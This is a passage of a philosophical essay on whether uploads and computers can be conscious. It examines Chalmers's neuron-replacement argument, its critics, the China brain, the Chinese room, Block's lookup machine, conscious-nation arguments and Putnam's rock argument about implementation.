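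Extending the argument from Robot to a program on a digital computer also requires the premise that neurons, and any other parts of the brain that matter, follow computable rules. Chalmers describes how the transfer could happen gradually. Tiny robots attach to neurons, learn to predict their behavior, and then replace them, passing their work by radio to a computer outside the skull. If a half-uploaded person still has all his experiences, the full upload presumably does too.

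The story has a second premise, that the computer's physical states affect one another in the same pattern as Dave's neurons did. The principle applies to the computer only if this is true. Robot has a separate chip for each neuron, but an ordinary computer might use the same few processors to update a long list of numbers that stand for billions of neurons. Whether such a computer has the right pattern is part of the dispute about implementation, the relation between an abstract computation and the machine that carries it out. In *Which Computations Do I Care About?*, Tomasik accepts the replacement argument, although he rejects Chalmers's view of what consciousness is. But he has "some trouble accepting" that a program which merely updates a list of particle positions could be a conscious copy of his mind. He still leans towards treating software like hardware, because real physics also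 consists of many small updates and a mind shows up only in the larger pattern.

Maria's upload is a functional isomorph of her brain only if her technicians can work out from their record how each neuron responds. If they can't, neither argument applies to it.

### Whether any chip could replace a neuron

If the chemical exchanges that Rosa Cao emphasises are part of a neuron's job, the replacement chips may be impossible to make. In *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, she adds that a neuron alters itself as it works. Cao counts these alterations among the neuron's outputs because they change how it will respond later, so a replacement would have to match them. It would also have to match the neuron's speed, because a signal's usefulness often depends on its timing. Simulating a single interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond takes enormous computing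 resources. A chip that modelled a neuron in that much detail might be impossible to make small enough or fast enough to work in a brain.

Chalmers replies to such objections that if no chip can match a neuron, then Dave has no silicon isomorph, and organisational invariance implies nothing about silicon systems. On his view, the principle still holds for any isomorphs that do exist. Cao agrees that her argument is compatible with the principle. Chalmers adds that a merely technical obstacle, such as a lack of room for the chip, should not matter. He argues that gradual replacement will surely be possible between some pairs of systems, and that it would be arbitrary if the principle held only for those.

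This protects the principle, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to upload. A functionalist who expects uploads to be conscious must also claim that most of the molecular detail can be left out. She has some grounds for this, since the organisation needs to be only fine enough to determine how a person is disposed to behave, and brains keep working as their molecules are replaced. A full simulation also doesn't need to release real chemicals, because the program can track their concentrations as numbers. But the people in the middle of the series need real chemicals wherever chips meet living tissue. If the laws of nature rule out a chip that can supply them properly, they also rule out Joe, and it is less clear why his strange condition should count against the view that Robot feels nothing. For uploads, the argument therefore depends on facts about neurons that a thought experiment cannot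 establish.

### Whether a loss could go unnoticed

Both arguments rely on the claim that a rational, attentive person could not be so wrong about his own experiences. People with Anton syndrome, who are blind but believe they can see, seem to be counterexamples. Chalmers sets such cases aside because the patients' reasoning is impaired, whereas Joe's mind works as well as Dave's. Block replied in a 2023 book that Joe is impaired too, in the processes he uses to tell what he is experiencing. Those processes are functionally the same as Dave's, but concluding that they are therefore healthy assumes that only function matters, which is the point in dispute.

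Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, observed that if the front of the brain gets exactly the same signals as before, it is not at all absurd that introspection should miss a real change in experience. *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument* (2024) adds that the argument is meant for people who are unsure whether Robot is conscious. Robot says it is conscious, so these people must already doubt what Robot says about itself. They should have the same doubts about a system with one living neuron left, and it is hard to see where along the series the doubts should stop. They trust what Dave says about himself, and they could extend either that trust or their doubts about Robot to Joe, who falls between them. Chalmers gives no reason to extend the trust rather than the doubts.

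Schwitzgebel also explains how Joe would come to be wrong. Suppose introspection happens in one small part of the brain, which checks the visual areas for a red experience. If Joe's visual areas are silicon and have no such experience, they will still return the same signal as living ones, because the surgeons designed them to. He compares this to looking at a red tree through a device that turns its light green, where even someone with excellent eyesight will say that the tree is green. Schwitzgebel admits that introspection is surely messier than this, but any process that produces Dave's reports will produce the same reports in Joe.

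A functionalist can answer that this shows only how Joe would go wrong if experience did depend on living tissue. The observer of the tree can discover her mistake by walking round the device, but no test or amount of reflection could reveal Joe's mistake to him or anyone else. Chalmers predicts that once people have friends and relatives with partly silicon brains who behave normally, few will seriously think that these friends and relatives have lost their experiences. He is probably right, but people's belief would do little to settle the matter, because the friends and relatives would behave the same way if their experiences had faded.

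### The same judgements from the same causes

Schwitzgebel's explanation can be turned into an argument for functionalism. If silicon without experience would send the same signals as living tissue with it, then those signals are all that Dave's judgement rests on as well. Applied to a whole brain, the argument runs as follows:

1. Maria judges that she is in pain because of processes in her brain.
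2. An accurate simulation of her brain goes through a counterpart of each step and arrives at the same judgement.
3. If the simulation feels nothing, its judgement is false, even though it came about in the same way as Maria's true one.
4. In that case, those steps would have led Maria to judge that she was in pain whether or not they came with any pain, and it looks like luck that she is right.
5. But it is not luck that people are right about being in pain.
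6. So the simulation feels pain too.

A biological theorist will reject the fourth step, and she can use the tree example to explain why. Someone who sees a green tree in good light isn't right by luck just because an engineer could have fooled her. On the biological theorist's view, Maria's pain is the brain activity that causes her judgement. Human brains contain no chips, so judgements with that sort of cause are reliably true in everyone who has ever lived.

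The functionalist can ask why people's judgements about their own experiences should be reliable. Animals can tell ripe fruit from unripe by sight because those with worse eyes found less food. No similar pressure could have made people's judgements sensitive to the difference between a neuron and a perfect substitute, since the two lead to the same behaviour. On the biological view, people are right about their pains because they happen to be made of the right material. If evolution had built us from the substitutes, we would describe our pains in the same words and be wrong every time. Schwitzgebel makes a similar argument, which he calls Copernican. The universe probably contains many alien species that behave as intelligently as we do but have very different structures, and it would be suspiciously lucky if we were among the few with the right material for experience. He therefore accepts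 something close to Chalmers's conclusion, though he rejects the argument from fading qualia.

The argument from luck may prove too much. If brain processes explain why Maria judges that she is in pain, and her pain is something over and above those processes, then her being right looks like luck whether or not computers are involved. Chalmers discussed this in 2018 as an argument for illusionism, since one way to remove the coincidence is to deny that judgements about phenomenal consciousness are true. Functionalists who identify pain with a state that plays a certain causal role avoid the problem, because on their view the pain causes the judgement. Chalmers cannot say that. He can say that a law of nature ties experiences to the organisation that produces the judgements, but then it is puzzling that the law matches experiences to judgements so neatly.

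Tomasik once relied on the related principle that two versions of your brain deserve equal moral weight if you could not tell from the inside which one you were. By 2016 he thought this slightly inadequate, partly because "telling" is hard to define. For example, a person with severe aphasia may be unable to say which mind is hers. The principle also assumes that each version has a first-person perspective, which someone who doubts that simulations are conscious would question.

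### Mogensen's reply

Mogensen grants for the sake of argument that conscious people can generally judge their experiences correctly, but he thinks a biological theorist can still deny that Robot is conscious. Suppose that Dave's experience of the game is identical to a certain pattern of brain activity, much as water is identical to liquid H₂O and not to any clear liquid that people can drink. Mogensen also assumes that "conscious" is vague, that an experience belongs to a pattern of activity across the whole brain, and that no part of this pattern would be conscious on its own.

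As chips replace neurons, the pattern of activity stays the same, but it becomes less and less clear whether it is still a pattern of *brain* activity. Mogensen compares this to a bronze statue of Aristotle whose admirers replace it with gold, one tiny piece at a time. At some stage there is no fact of the matter about whether a bronze stands on the pedestal, but there is never a bronze of somebody else. In the same way, Joe never definitely has a pink and muffled experience. Early in the series he definitely has Dave's vivid experience, and at the end he definitely has no experience. In between, it is indeterminate whether he has the vivid experience or none at all. So Joe is never definitely conscious and wrong about what his experience is like.

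On one common theory of vagueness, we can't truly say of any particular neuron that replacing it ended the experience either. On this theory, a vague sentence is true only if it is true wherever we might reasonably draw the line. "Joe's experience ended with the 40-billionth neuron" is true if we draw the line there but false if we draw it one neuron later, so it is not true. However, "Joe's experience ended with some neuron or other" is true wherever we draw the line. Other philosophers, called epistemicists, hold that every vague word has a sharp cut-off that nobody can know. Both theories can seem to imply that vivid experience vanishes suddenly after all.

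Mogensen thinks even this would not be absurd. If someone writes "Teru is wearing brightly colored yellow socks" over and over, pressing more lightly each time, the writing gets fainter until the pencil leaves no sentence on the page. But the socks it describes stay just as bright for as long as there is a sentence. Joe's experience might likewise represent bright uniforms until it disappears, while whatever carries that content decays. He would have trouble noticing the decay, because people who attend to an experience mostly end up attending to what it represents, such as the blue of the sky.

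If the surgeons start with the visual neurons, Mogensen's assumption about whole-brain patterns rules out a Joe who hears the game but sees nothing and fails to notice. Such a case would revive Chalmers's argument, but on this assumption the remaining living parts do not have experiences of their own. Chalmers accepts a similar view about the unity of experience, with some caveats. Those who reject it often do so because they think activity in a small region at the back of the brain is enough for visual experience. But a person might be unable to report such local activity, so people who reject the view for this reason also have reason to doubt the claim about introspection that Chalmers needs.

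One functionalist reply is that consciousness cannot have borderline cases, a view held by many philosophers, including Chalmers. Mogensen answers that insisting on this comes close to begging the question against someone who thinks that experience is brain activity, since what counts as brain activity is obviously vague.

The case of the visual neurons gives functionalists a better reply. Suppose there are so few of these neurons that, after they are replaced, the whole system still clearly counts as a brain. Joe then has Dave's full colour vision, though no living neuron in his head encodes colour. Mogensen has to accept that silicon can do what the visual neurons did, as long as there is enough living tissue elsewhere. A functionalist will ask what that tissue contributes, given that chips would do everything it does. The only available answer is that without that tissue the system would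 not be a brain, and this persuades only those who already think that experience is a kind of brain activity.

Mogensen claims only that people who hold this view can keep it without accepting anything absurd about Joe, not that he has shown the view to be true. In his 2024 working paper of the same title, he describes fading qualia as arguably the strongest argument that consciousness does not depend on what a system is made of, and concludes that the argument's weaknesses should make us less confident in that claim.

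## Cases in which the right program seems to lack a mind

The replacement argument relies on how absurd it seems that Joe could lose his experiences without noticing. Critics of functionalism also appeal to absurdity, by describing systems that almost nobody would expect to have a mind, even though they have the organisation, or run the program, that a functionalist considers enough for one.

### A nation that works like a brain

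In *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), Block first imagines a body that looks human but has a crowd of little men in its hollow head. Lights show which signals are arriving from the sense organs, buttons send signals to the muscles, and a card on a bulletin board shows the system's current state. Each man carries out one cell of a machine table like the drinks machine's, but this table describes you. One man, for example, waits until the card reads G and light 17 comes on, then presses button 191 and changes the card to M.

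Block then replaces the little men with the people of China, which he chose because it had a billion inhabitants. They carry two-way radios linked to the artificial body, and satellites display the state card where everyone can see it. The whole system follows your table for one hour.

One version of functionalism identifies mental states with states in such a table. If it is right, the nation is in pain whenever it is in the state that the theory identifies with your pain. Block doubts that the nation has any experiences. If it has none, it can be in that state without being in pain, so pain must be something other than that state. Anyone who doubts that the nation has experiences therefore has reason to doubt this version of functionalism.

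An hour is long enough, because a system follows a table if it would respond correctly to any input, whether or not that input ever comes, and this is true of the nation for the whole hour. Block also thinks it doesn't matter that the nation would be slow. We might meet intelligent aliens who seem almost lifeless to us until we watch them in time-lapse and see them chatting.

The size of the crowd is a more serious problem. According to Sayan (1987), in *A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument*, Paul and Patricia Churchland replied that representing the complexity of a mind this way would take at least 10^30,000,000 people. The observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. Nobody can picture such a crowd, so our reaction to a billion people with radios may be a poor guide to it. But the number is so large because a table needs a separate entry for every state of the whole system.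 If each person did the job of one neuron instead, about 10^11 people would be enough, a hundred times the population of Block's China.

The neuron version also threatens more kinds of functionalism. Someone who thinks that a mind needs the organisation of a brain's neurons can agree with Block about the original nation, because it has one state card where a brain has billions of interacting parts. That reason doesn't apply to a nation in which each person does what a neuron does, and Chalmers's principle implies that such a nation would have your experiences. In *Four Challenges to Functionalism*, Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson describe a neuron-level version and conclude that if it lacks mental states like ours, almost every variety of functionalism is false. One exception may be Piccinini's more recent view, which ties mental states to particular kinds of mechanism. The blog essay *China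 brain* points out that people passing radio messages need not form a mechanism of the right kind.

Putnam had tried to exclude such cases, including swarms of bees, by stipulating that nothing that feels pain is made up of parts that could feel pain themselves. Block replies with a story about tiny people who fly spaceships the size of elementary particles so skilfully that the fleets behave just like carbon and oxygen. If you ate and breathed these fleets for a few years, your body would consist mostly of spaceships. Block thinks you would still feel pain, since your brain chemistry would work as before. He concludes that the nation must seem mindless for some reason other than having people inside it. He suspects that our reaction comes from a reasonable belief that minds like ours depend on our psychology or neurophysiology.

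For this reason, Block aims the example mainly at functionalists who define mental states by common-sense beliefs about them. If every truth of scientific psychology held for a system, he would accept that it had memories and beliefs, but he would still doubt that it had qualia.

A functionalist can answer this remaining doubt with the replacement argument. Instead of chips, surgeons could replace Dave's neurons with radio links to people who each do the work of one neuron. These people would have to react within milliseconds, which real people cannot do. But if they could, anyone who thinks Dave's experience would survive the replacement of his neurons with chips has the same reason to think it would survive their replacement with people.

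### The Chinese room

Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) is about understanding. Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had written programs that answered questions about short stories. If a man in a story stormed out of a restaurant without paying because his hamburger was burnt, a program could work out that he hadn't eaten it, though this isn't stated in the story. Searle uses "strong AI" to mean the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands.

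He imagines that he is locked in a room with piles of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and a set of rules in English. The rules tell him which symbols to pass out in response to the symbols that come in, and they identify the symbols only by their shapes. Searle doesn't know that the people outside call the incoming symbols stories and questions. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he does not understand a word of them. The argument is:

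1. If running a certain program were enough for understanding Chinese, anyone who ran it would understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run any program in the room and still not understand Chinese.
3. So running a program is not enough for understanding Chinese.

Searle's argument threatens computational functionalism however finely it specifies the mind's program, because it does not matter which program Searle follows. It does not threaten functionalists who think the mind's organisation isn't computational. The argument is about understanding, not experience, though Searle says the same applies to pain and love.

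Defenders of the systems reply reject the first premise. They say that Searle is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the scratch paper and the stored symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The system would then contain nothing that wasn't in him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Some critics say that his head would then contain two subsystems, one that understands English and another that understands Chinese. Searle objects that their only reason for thinking the second one understands is that it has the right inputs, outputs and program, and whether those are enough is the question at issue. He thinks that by the same standard his stomach would understand things too, since it can also be described as processing information.

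Searle is right that the systems reply gives no independent reason to think the system understands. But if a person memorises the rules and still doesn't understand Chinese, the system might understand it, because what is true of a person need not be true of everything that happens inside him. A computer can emulate another model of computer, and the emulated machine may open files that the host's own programs can't read. Similarly, someone who memorised the rules might host a mind whose knowledge he did not share. If we asked in Chinese whether that mind understood the language, the answer would be that it understood perfectly well. His sincere report in English that he knew no Chinese would not be evidence about the other mind.

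The brain simulator reply is closer to Maria's case. Its defenders imagine a program that reproduces every neuron firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker as she reads a story. Searle finds this an odd proposal from believers in strong AI, since their idea was that we could understand the mind without knowing how the brain works. He then replaces the computer with a network of water pipes that has one connection for each synapse. A man looks up which valves to open, and Chinese answers come out at the far end. Searle says that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, and that the man could again run the whole system in his imagination. In his view, the pipes copy the formal pattern of the firings but not the brain's power to produce understanding.

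A human brain has about a hundred trillion connections, so a man who opened one valve a second would need about three million years to open each of them once. When we picture a man among some pipes and see no understanding there, we are picturing something far smaller than the network Searle's example requires. The man also does for the pipes what chemistry does for synapses, and nobody expects the chemistry to understand Chinese. Searle may be right that the network would understand nothing, but the example gives someone who disagrees little reason to change her mind.

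Searle applies the same reasoning to a robot with a camera and moving limbs, much like Maria's artificial body. Some of the symbols the man receives now come from the camera, and some of those he sends out move the legs, but he doesn't know this and still understands nothing. Searle admits that we would find it irresistible to credit a robot with a mind if it behaved just like a person, but he thinks we should stop doing so once we learn that a program accounts for its behaviour.

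### A reply stored for every remark

In the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) considers an improved version of the idea behind the test, namely that intelligence is the capacity to give sensible replies to any series of remarks.

Block's counterexample is a machine that only looks up its replies. Programmers list every conversation that two parties could type in an hour and in which at least one of them talks sensibly. They might choose the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give, to give the machine a consistent personality. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds all the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the second line. When the judge answers, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three lines and types the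 fourth line of one of them. It can reply sensibly to anything, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because any wit in its replies came from the programmers.

Nobody could build such a machine. If the judge had only ten things to choose from at each turn, a conversation with a hundred turns could go 10^100 ways, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. But Block's argument only requires the list to be finite. He argues that the machine could in principle also control a robot, because an intelligent being's senses might distinguish only finitely many stimuli in a given time.

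A functionalist can agree that the machine is unintelligent. Block is arguing against behaviourism, and he thinks the machine lacks the necessary "richness" of information processing, though he admits he can't say much about what this is. On most functionalist views, the machine has the wrong internal organisation, so the example refutes only the view that the right relation between inputs and outputs is enough for a mind. Maria's upload has a counterpart for each of her neurons, so it is no more like the machine than her brain was.

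Block still uses the machine against one defence of functionalism. Some functionalists had said that they would not think less of a friend who turned out to have little men in his head, on the grounds that internal differences that never affect behaviour are irrelevant to intelligence. If the machine is unintelligent, such differences can be relevant, and a functionalist has to explain why it makes no difference whether neurons or people do the processing. In *Behaviorism and psychologism*, Ben-Yami argues instead that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processing, shows that it is unintelligent. If he is right, behaviourists can also agree with Block that the machine is unintelligent.

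### A brain worked out on paper

The argument from pen and paper cannot be answered by saying that the system has the wrong algorithm. Computational Functionalism Debate, a project led by Chris Percy that collects arguments for and against digital consciousness, gives a recent statement of it, which Vasco reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum with some added comments:

1. If computational functionalism is true, a computer can be conscious because of the algorithm it runs.
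2. A person could carry out the same algorithm by hand, multiplying the same numbers with a pen and paper.
3. So if computational functionalism is true, writing out these sums would produce the same experience.

The result might be the experience of being you at this moment. Someone could start the calculation a thousand years from now and take another thousand to finish it, but the experience would seem to last no longer than your present second.

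This argument is aimed at computational functionalists who think digital computers can be conscious. They can't reply that the calculation is too coarse, because it includes every step the computer would take. A functionalist who thinks a mind needs analog processes or a real body can accept the argument and hold that neither the computer nor the paper is conscious. Others could deny that a clerk with a pile of paper has the right pattern of causes. Whether it does depends on what implementing a program requires.

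Vasco rejects computational functionalism partly because digital computers perform only AND, OR and NOT operations, and it is hard to see how any set of these could be conscious. Leibniz made a similar point when he imagined walking around inside a thinking machine as big as a mill and finding only parts that push one another. But it is equally hard to see how a set of chemical reactions between cells could be conscious, and some are, so the difficulty of imagining a conscious computer shows little about whether one is possible.

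If your brain follows the known laws of physics, someone with unlimited time and paper could in principle work out everything you would ever think and say. A commenter named Toby finds it easier to believe that paper can have experiences than that there would be no conscious you if this calculation were all that had ever existed. Vasco answers that consciousness depends on how a system produces its thoughts and words. Pen and paper can go through the same steps as a digital computer, but in Vasco's view they can only match a brain's inputs and outputs. Someone who accepts this can consistently think that brains are conscious while the paper and the computer are not. They would still need a reason to think that no calculation can go through the brain's own steps, or that the physical process matters as well as the steps.

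They also disagree about slowness. Toby points out that on a spaceship travelling near the speed of light, everything in your brain slows down relative to clocks on Earth, and you remain conscious. Vasco replies that you would age normally by the ship's own clocks, whereas the written calculation would be slow even by the clock on the clerk's desk. This difference is real, but it doesn't show that slow minds are impossible, and the definition of an algorithm doesn't specify how fast its steps must follow one another. A functionalist could add a rule that the steps must happen close together in space and time. According to the project, such a rule might lead to testable predictions, but it would be hard to justify, and adopting it would mean giving up some of the usual reasons for accepting computational functionalism.

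### Storms and calculations

Searle points out that nobody expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to drench us, or a simulated fire to burn down the neighbourhood. He asks why anyone would expect a simulation of understanding to understand anything. Many people have since repeated his point as the slogan that a simulated storm makes nothing wet.

The slogan works as an argument only if simulating a thing never produces the thing itself, and simulated computers are an exception. If a laptop simulates a pocket calculator and adds 17 and 25, it really does add them, and the answer is as useful as the calculator's. A simulated game of chess can also be a game of chess. Addition and chess require only that the right steps follow one another, which a simulation can preserve, whereas a storm has to move actual water. Anyone who uses the slogan against uploads must therefore already believe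 that a mind is more like a storm than a calculation.

Searle anticipated part of this reply. His opponents say that minds and computers both process information, while storms do not. He answers that if processing information requires understanding what it means, computers don't do it. A computer that prints "4" when someone types "2 plus 2 equals?" doesn't know that "4" means 4. If processing information doesn't require understanding, he argues, then stomachs and hurricanes do it too, because an observer can describe their inputs and outputs as information. He later claimed that even a wall runs a word processor under some description.

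The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* explains that, on the view Searle calls weak AI, computers only simulate thought, and even their calculation is "as-if" calculation. Someone who holds this view can deny that the laptop really adds. But Searle himself says that his desk adding machine has "calculating capacities, but no intentionality", where intentionality is the feature of mental states that makes them about something. So he accepts that a machine can, in some sense, calculate without understanding. A simulation of calculation in this sense is still calculation, and the slogan gives no reason to think that minds are different.

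Some of what a mind does looks more like calculation, which a simulation can actually carry out. Maria's upload, for example, could really work out her tax bill. Pain is harder to classify because it may require certain physical processes in living tissue. If so, simulating those processes would no more produce pain than simulating rain makes the ground wet. Some people reply that a simulated storm does make the people in the simulation wet, and that an upload's pain would likewise be real for the upload. This reply assumes that someone in the simulation can feel the pain, which is what people who compare simulated minds to simulated rain deny.

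### A conscious United States

Materialists, here the same as physicalists, often share the feeling that a nation could not have experiences of its own. In Schwitzgebel (2014), *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*, the argument is that most of them have no good way to justify it:

1. If materialism is true, you are conscious because the matter you are made of has the right kind of organisation.
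2. Materialists should accept that rabbits are conscious, and that aliens who behave much as we do could be conscious even if their bodies worked very differently.
3. Some of these aliens could have minds spread over separate bodies or made up of many small animals.
4. So a conscious being need not be in one piece, or be cleverer than a rabbit.
5. The United States has the features that materialists usually say make brains special.
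6. So if materialism is true, the United States is probably conscious.

Schwitzgebel invents two species to support the third step. The supersquids have most of their brains in a thousand detachable tentacles, which roam the sea and communicate by light signals. The antheads look like woolly mammoths, but have ten million insects instead of neurons. They think about ten times more slowly than we do and love Shakespeare, although no single insect knows anything about him. Schwitzgebel thinks that denying these creatures experiences would be prejudice, the same prejudice that some supersquid philosophers in his story show when they can't believe that anything with chemical nerves is conscious.

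For the fifth step, he compares the United States with a brain. The country has about 300 million people, and each of their eyes has around 100 million light-sensitive cells. If other people's actions account for even one three-hundredth of what these cells detect, Americans have about as many visual connections with one another as a brain has connections between neurons. The country also pursues goals and monitors itself. It responded to the attack on New York in 2001, its army goes around mountains, and its Census Bureau counts its residents.

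One way to deny that groups of people are conscious is to say that no conscious being can have conscious parts. Giulio Tononi's theory that consciousness is integrated information includes a rule of this kind, under which only the most integrated level of a nested system is conscious. Schwitzgebel objects that, under this rule, one more postal vote in a large enough election might make every voter lose consciousness without anyone noticing. Kammerer (2015) defended a different principle in *How a Materialist Can Deny That the United States is Probably Conscious*. Schwitzgebel (2016) replied in *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?* that this principle seems ad hoc and may not exclude all actual groups. The principle also makes a group's consciousness depend on internal details of its members in a way he finds implausible.

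Chalmers suggested a more promising objection, without endorsing it. The country's abilities may come mostly from those of individual people, and only slightly from how those people are connected. If two clever people sat inside a robot and decided together what it should do, we wouldn't need to credit the robot with a mind. The objection would distinguish the United States from the antheads, whose insects are individually stupid, and from Block's nation, where each person follows one simple rule and could do so without knowing what any of it is for. Materialists of this kind therefore still face Block's problem.

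A materialist can also reject the second step and insist that only brains like those on Earth can be conscious, but then she has to defend what Schwitzgebel calls neurochauvinism. *New Paper in Draft* (Schwitzgebel 2012) leaves open whether we should accept that the country is conscious, give up materialism, find a good reason to keep materialism while denying that the country is conscious, or become more sceptical about this style of metaphysics. But a materialist who objects that computational functionalism absurdly implies conscious nations has to show that her own view doesn't imply them too.

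### How far to trust these reactions

Block doesn't think intuitions like these are enough by themselves, since people once found it obvious that the earth does not move. He also observes that no physical mechanism seems likely to have experiences, least of all a brain, which looks like a lump of grey jelly. We ignore such doubts about brains only because we know that we have both brains and experiences, and we have no comparable knowledge about nations or piles of paper.

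Block's argument therefore relies on a rule: we should not accept a theory with an absurd consequence if we have no independent reason to believe the consequence, no way to explain the absurdity away, and no good reason to believe the theory. How much the nation counts against functionalism depends on how good the arguments for functionalism are. In 1978, Block thought there were hardly any. Chalmers published the replacement argument in 1995, and anyone it persuades has a good reason to believe functionalism.

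Functionalists can also try to explain away the apparent absurdity of these cases. We normally recognise minds by faces, voices and movements at roughly our own speed, and the nation's radios and the clerk's sums have none of these. We would probably find such systems mindless even if they were conscious. This weakens our reaction as evidence against functionalism, but it is not evidence that the systems are conscious.

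The same caution applies to the replacement argument, because nobody has met anyone like Joe either. The project also argues that someone who accepts conscious paper despite its strangeness needs a reason other than strangeness to reject panpsychism, the view that consciousness is everywhere. A functionalist can say that we know something about how well rational people judge their own experiences, but nothing about what it is like to be a nation. That is a reason to trust the intuition about Joe somewhat more than the one about the nation, though what we know comes entirely from people with living brains.

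Block also says that the best explanation for the people-filled robot's screams is that someone designed it to imitate us. This explanation fits Maria's upload less well, because the technicians copied her neurons and did not write its complaints. But its complaints are no better a test of whether it has experiences than Dave's reports after the surgery.

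## Whether running a computation is an objective physical fact

Every argument so far assumes that there is a fact about which program a system runs. Computational functionalism depends on this assumption, because if a computer ran Maria's program only under a description that somebody chose, whether her upload was in pain would also depend on that choice.

Putnam, who first proposed that minds are computing machines, came to think that physical systems run programs far too easily for running one to explain having a mind. In an appendix to his 1988 book *Representation and Reality*, he gave a proof that every ordinary physical system runs every automaton of a certain simple kind.

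### Putnam's rock

A finite automaton is a machine with a limited number of states and a fixed rule for moving between them. The drinks machine is one, with coins as its inputs. Putnam started with automata that have no inputs, such as one that switches back and forth between states A and B. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, reconstructs the test Putnam seems to have had in mind. On this test, a physical system runs such an automaton for a while if we can match its physical states to the automaton's states so that, whenever one physical state causes another, the automaton's rule leads from the state matched to the first to the state matched to the second.

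Take a rock between 12:00 and 12:04. Radiation and gravity from its surroundings keep changing it very slightly, so Putnam assumes that it is never in exactly the same total state at two different times. Let *s*₁ be the whole range of states it goes through in the first minute, *s*₂ the range for the second minute, and so on. Now count the rock as being in state *a* whenever it is in *s*₁ or *s*₃, and in state *b* whenever it is in *s*₂ or *s*₄:

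| Minute beginning | State of the rock | Group | Paired with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | *s*₁ | *a* | A |
| 12:01 | *s*₂ | *b* | B |
| 12:02 | *s*₃ | *a* | A |
| 12:03 | *s*₄ | *b* | B |

The rock has run the sequence A, B, A, B. If we had wanted an automaton that goes from A to B to C and back to A, we would have grouped *s*₁ with *s*₄ and kept the other two states separate. With enough short intervals, we can pair any object that never repeats a state with any automaton that has no inputs. So if running the right automaton of this kind were enough for a mind, the rock would have a mind. Putnam concluded that computational functionalism could not be the basis of a theory of mind.

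In 1990, Searle published a similar but much less detailed claim that his wall, under the right interpretation, runs WordStar, a word-processing program. He concluded that computation exists only relative to an observer and is not a feature of the physical world in its own right.

### What would have happened otherwise

Chalmers objects that Putnam's pairing fits only what the rock happened to do. He does not rely on the objection many people think of first, that "either *s*₁ or *s*₃" is an arbitrary grouping and not a real state of the rock. If having a mind is an objective fact, that objection needs an objective distinction between natural and unnatural groupings, and he doubts there is one that would rule out this one.

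If a cloud had covered the sun at 12:01, the rock might have cooled a little and entered a state outside all four ranges, in which case *a* would not have led to *b*. When a computer runs a program, each state leads reliably to the next in almost any ordinary circumstances. Putnam argued that someone who knew everything about the rock in its first minute could work out its state in the second. But he assumed this person also knew what light and heat would reach the rock during the second minute, and Chalmers replies that this is no better than assuming the second state from the start.

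The rock also lacks the parts of the automaton that this run never used. Suppose the automaton has two more states, C and D, which alternate in the same way but never come up if it starts in A. Putnam's pairing matches no physical states to them. Chalmers therefore requires that every rule of the automaton hold, even those the system never has occasion to follow. If the rule is that C leads to D, then any physical state paired with C must be one that would lead to a state paired with D. The rock reproduces a trace of the automaton, the series of states in a single run, and many different automata could produce the same trace.

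Putnam objected that claims about what would have happened depend on how similar one possible world is to another, an idea he thought too vague to help. Chalmers answers that he doesn't need to compare possible worlds. The law of gravity also covers cases that never arise, and he asks only that the links between an automaton's states be lawful in the same way.

This requirement is easy to meet. The rock needs only a clock, which is any part that reliably goes through a series of different states, and a dial, which is any part that stays where someone puts it. When the dial is at 1, odd ticks of the clock count as A and even ticks as B. When it is at 2, odd ticks count as C and even ticks as D. The dial stays at 1, but if it had been at 2, C would have led to D. Chalmers proves that any system with a clock and a dial runs every automaton without inputs, and he thinks most physical objects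 probably contain both. He concludes that automata without inputs are too simple to describe a mind. Their states follow a fixed sequence, as in a wind-up toy, whereas a person would have acted differently if something different had happened to her.

Adding inputs to the automaton rules out the rock with the clock. The automaton's rules now have the form (input, state) → (next state, output), and again every one of them must hold. The drinks machine's next step depends on which coin it receives, but a clock moves on to the same next tick whatever anyone does. Searle's wall almost certainly fails as well. WordStar shows a "k" when someone types "k" and would have shown a "j" if she had typed "j", but there is no reason to think that any pattern in the wall would have changed to match.

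Putnam accepted that rocks do not run automata with inputs and outputs, but he argued that anything with the right behaviour does. If he was right, functionalism collapses into behaviourism, because two systems that behave alike would run the same automata however much they differed inside. Chalmers finds that a version of this result holds for any system that has a dial and keeps a record of its inputs. Suppose one automaton prints 0 whatever number it receives, and another also prints only 0s but works out whether each number is prime. If a machine running the first automaton has a dial and keeps a list of its inputs, each history of inputs leaves a different list, and we can pair each list with the state the second automaton would have reached after that history. Under this pairing the machine follows all the second automaton's rules, so it counts as testing for primes. By the same reasoning,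 functionalism would imply that any two people who behaved alike had the same mental states, as long as each carried a dial and a video camera to record their inputs.

Chalmers's solution is the combinatorial-state automaton, whose state is a list [*S*¹, *S*², …, *S*ⁿ] instead of the single unit used in the automata described so far. The list reflects the structure of a brain, whose state is made up of the states of billions of neurons that affect one another. Each item has a rule that determines its next value from the inputs and the current values of the items. To run such an automaton, a system must have a separate physical region for each item, and the rules must hold for every combination of values, including the vast majority that never occur. A rock has no part that would respond as one of Maria's neurons would if a second neuron fired and a third did not, so it does not run her brain's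 program.

Some systems would still wrongly count as running the program, but they would be enormous. For the trick with the list to work here, every part would have to store the records of all the other parts. A system with three parts would triple in size at every step, and after a hundred steps it would be about 5 × 10^47 times its original size. A system with as many parts as a brain would reach the limits of the universe in a fraction of a second. Chalmers thinks that even if such a system existed, it would not really run the program, so he accepts that his account needs a further condition. One of his suggestions is to require a uniform mechanism for each use of a rule, but he leaves it to others to make this precise.

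### Whether an ordinary computer passes the test

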